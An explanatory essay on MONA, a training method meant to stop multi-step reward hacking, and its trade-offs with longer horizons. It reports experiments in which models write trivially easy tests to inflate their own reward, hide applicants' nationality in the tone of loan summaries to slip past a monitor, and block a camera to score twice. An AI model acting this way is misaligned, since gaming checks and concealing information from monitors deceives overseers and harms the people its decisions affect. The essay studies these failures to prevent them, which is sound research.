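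Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking and tested the method in three settings. In this kind of reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers wouldn't want, and it needs at least two of those actions to get the reward.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was graded on those same tests. The reward for writing tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct, not on how well they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

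In the experiment, the reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose the agent's code would pass 60% of thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training gives thorough tests a total reward of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and trivial tests 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA gives both kinds 0.1 when the agent writes them, which removes the incentive to cheat with trivial tests but gives the agent no reason to prefer thorough ones. The model's existing habits therefore determined which kind it wrote.

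The second setting was a loan decision. A language model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and described an English applicant with the same income and expenses as having very little left over. The monitor detected almost none of this. The model's score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and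 the swap did not affect its score.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both into the hole. The agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box, as intended. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the researchers lengthened its horizon.

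### What the short horizon costs

By design, an agent trained with MONA earns less measured reward than one trained on the whole task. It also can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move.

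The same limit applies to delayed harm. If nobody knows that neglected pumps seize, a program with a long horizon can learn it from the repair bills. With MONA, the bill never affects the score of the decision that caused it, so the program doesn't learn it unless the overseer finds out some other way.

The obvious remedy of letting the overseer see how things turn out can undo the protection that a short horizon gives. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten text. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the text's tone, because this led the copy to decisions that scored well. They think the hindsight ratings tested on the television chatbot could likewise encourage multi-step hacking in future systems, so they would rather keep foresight ratings and use other methods against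 misleading answers.

Those other methods are necessary because MONA doesn't help with hacks that take only one step, including flattery. The agent also still has an incentive to convince its overseer that an action will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with MONA, like one trained on short episodes, could still pursue long-run goals, and they cite an earlier essay by Richard Ngo that questions the value of myopic training. They present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for today's systems, whose failures they think people can still detect and fix.

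There is little independent evidence. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the camera setting using data the original team had released. In a version with a neural network, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to none and the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath confirmed what the data show but didn't repeat those training runs.

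Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples which behaviour was intended and which was hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore can't show whether MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer once the agent becomes competent.

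### What divides the two positions

People who favour longer horizons argue that a system that ignores users' later behaviour will pursue immediate clicks even when this makes that behaviour worse. Krueger et al. and Farquhar et al. argue that a system rewarded for later results may improve them in ways that nobody intended and perhaps nobody recognises. Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on whether later rewards reflect the harm, whether an overseer can foresee it, and whether the system can influence whoever provides the reward.

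| Harm | Does later reward record it? | Could an overseer foresee it? | Can the system influence the source of reward? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pump fails in a way nobody expected | Yes | No | No | A longer horizon |
| Clickbait costs a site its readers' trust | Yes, as lost engagement | Usually | Yes, but the influence lowers reward | A longer horizon or an overseer's approval |
| Conspiracy theories change Bob's views | No, his rewards rise | Yes | Yes, Bob provides the reward | A short horizon with an overseer other than Bob |
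| An agent writes trivial tests for its own code | No, its score rises | Only if someone checks what the tests cover | Yes, the agent writes the tests | A short horizon |
| A chatbot flatters the person rating it | Often not | Yes, if someone else checks | Yes, within one answer | Neither horizon alone |

The second row shows why YouTube could reasonably lengthen its horizon to counter clickbait, and the third row shows why that change wouldn't reassure Krueger and colleagues. A recommender uses one objective for both kinds of content, so its designers can't choose a different horizon for each harm unless they can already tell the harms apart.

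A slow change in users' tastes is the hardest case because it may increase later reward, each recommendation may look harmless to an overseer, and the clicks come from the people whose tastes have changed. Heath suggests that MONA's short horizon suits this problem in principle, but that the hard part is building an approval signal that reflects what is good for users instead of what engages them.

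Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some settings. The most protective objective accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. They suggest that when nothing else a system could do passes, its designers should consider whether to build it at all.
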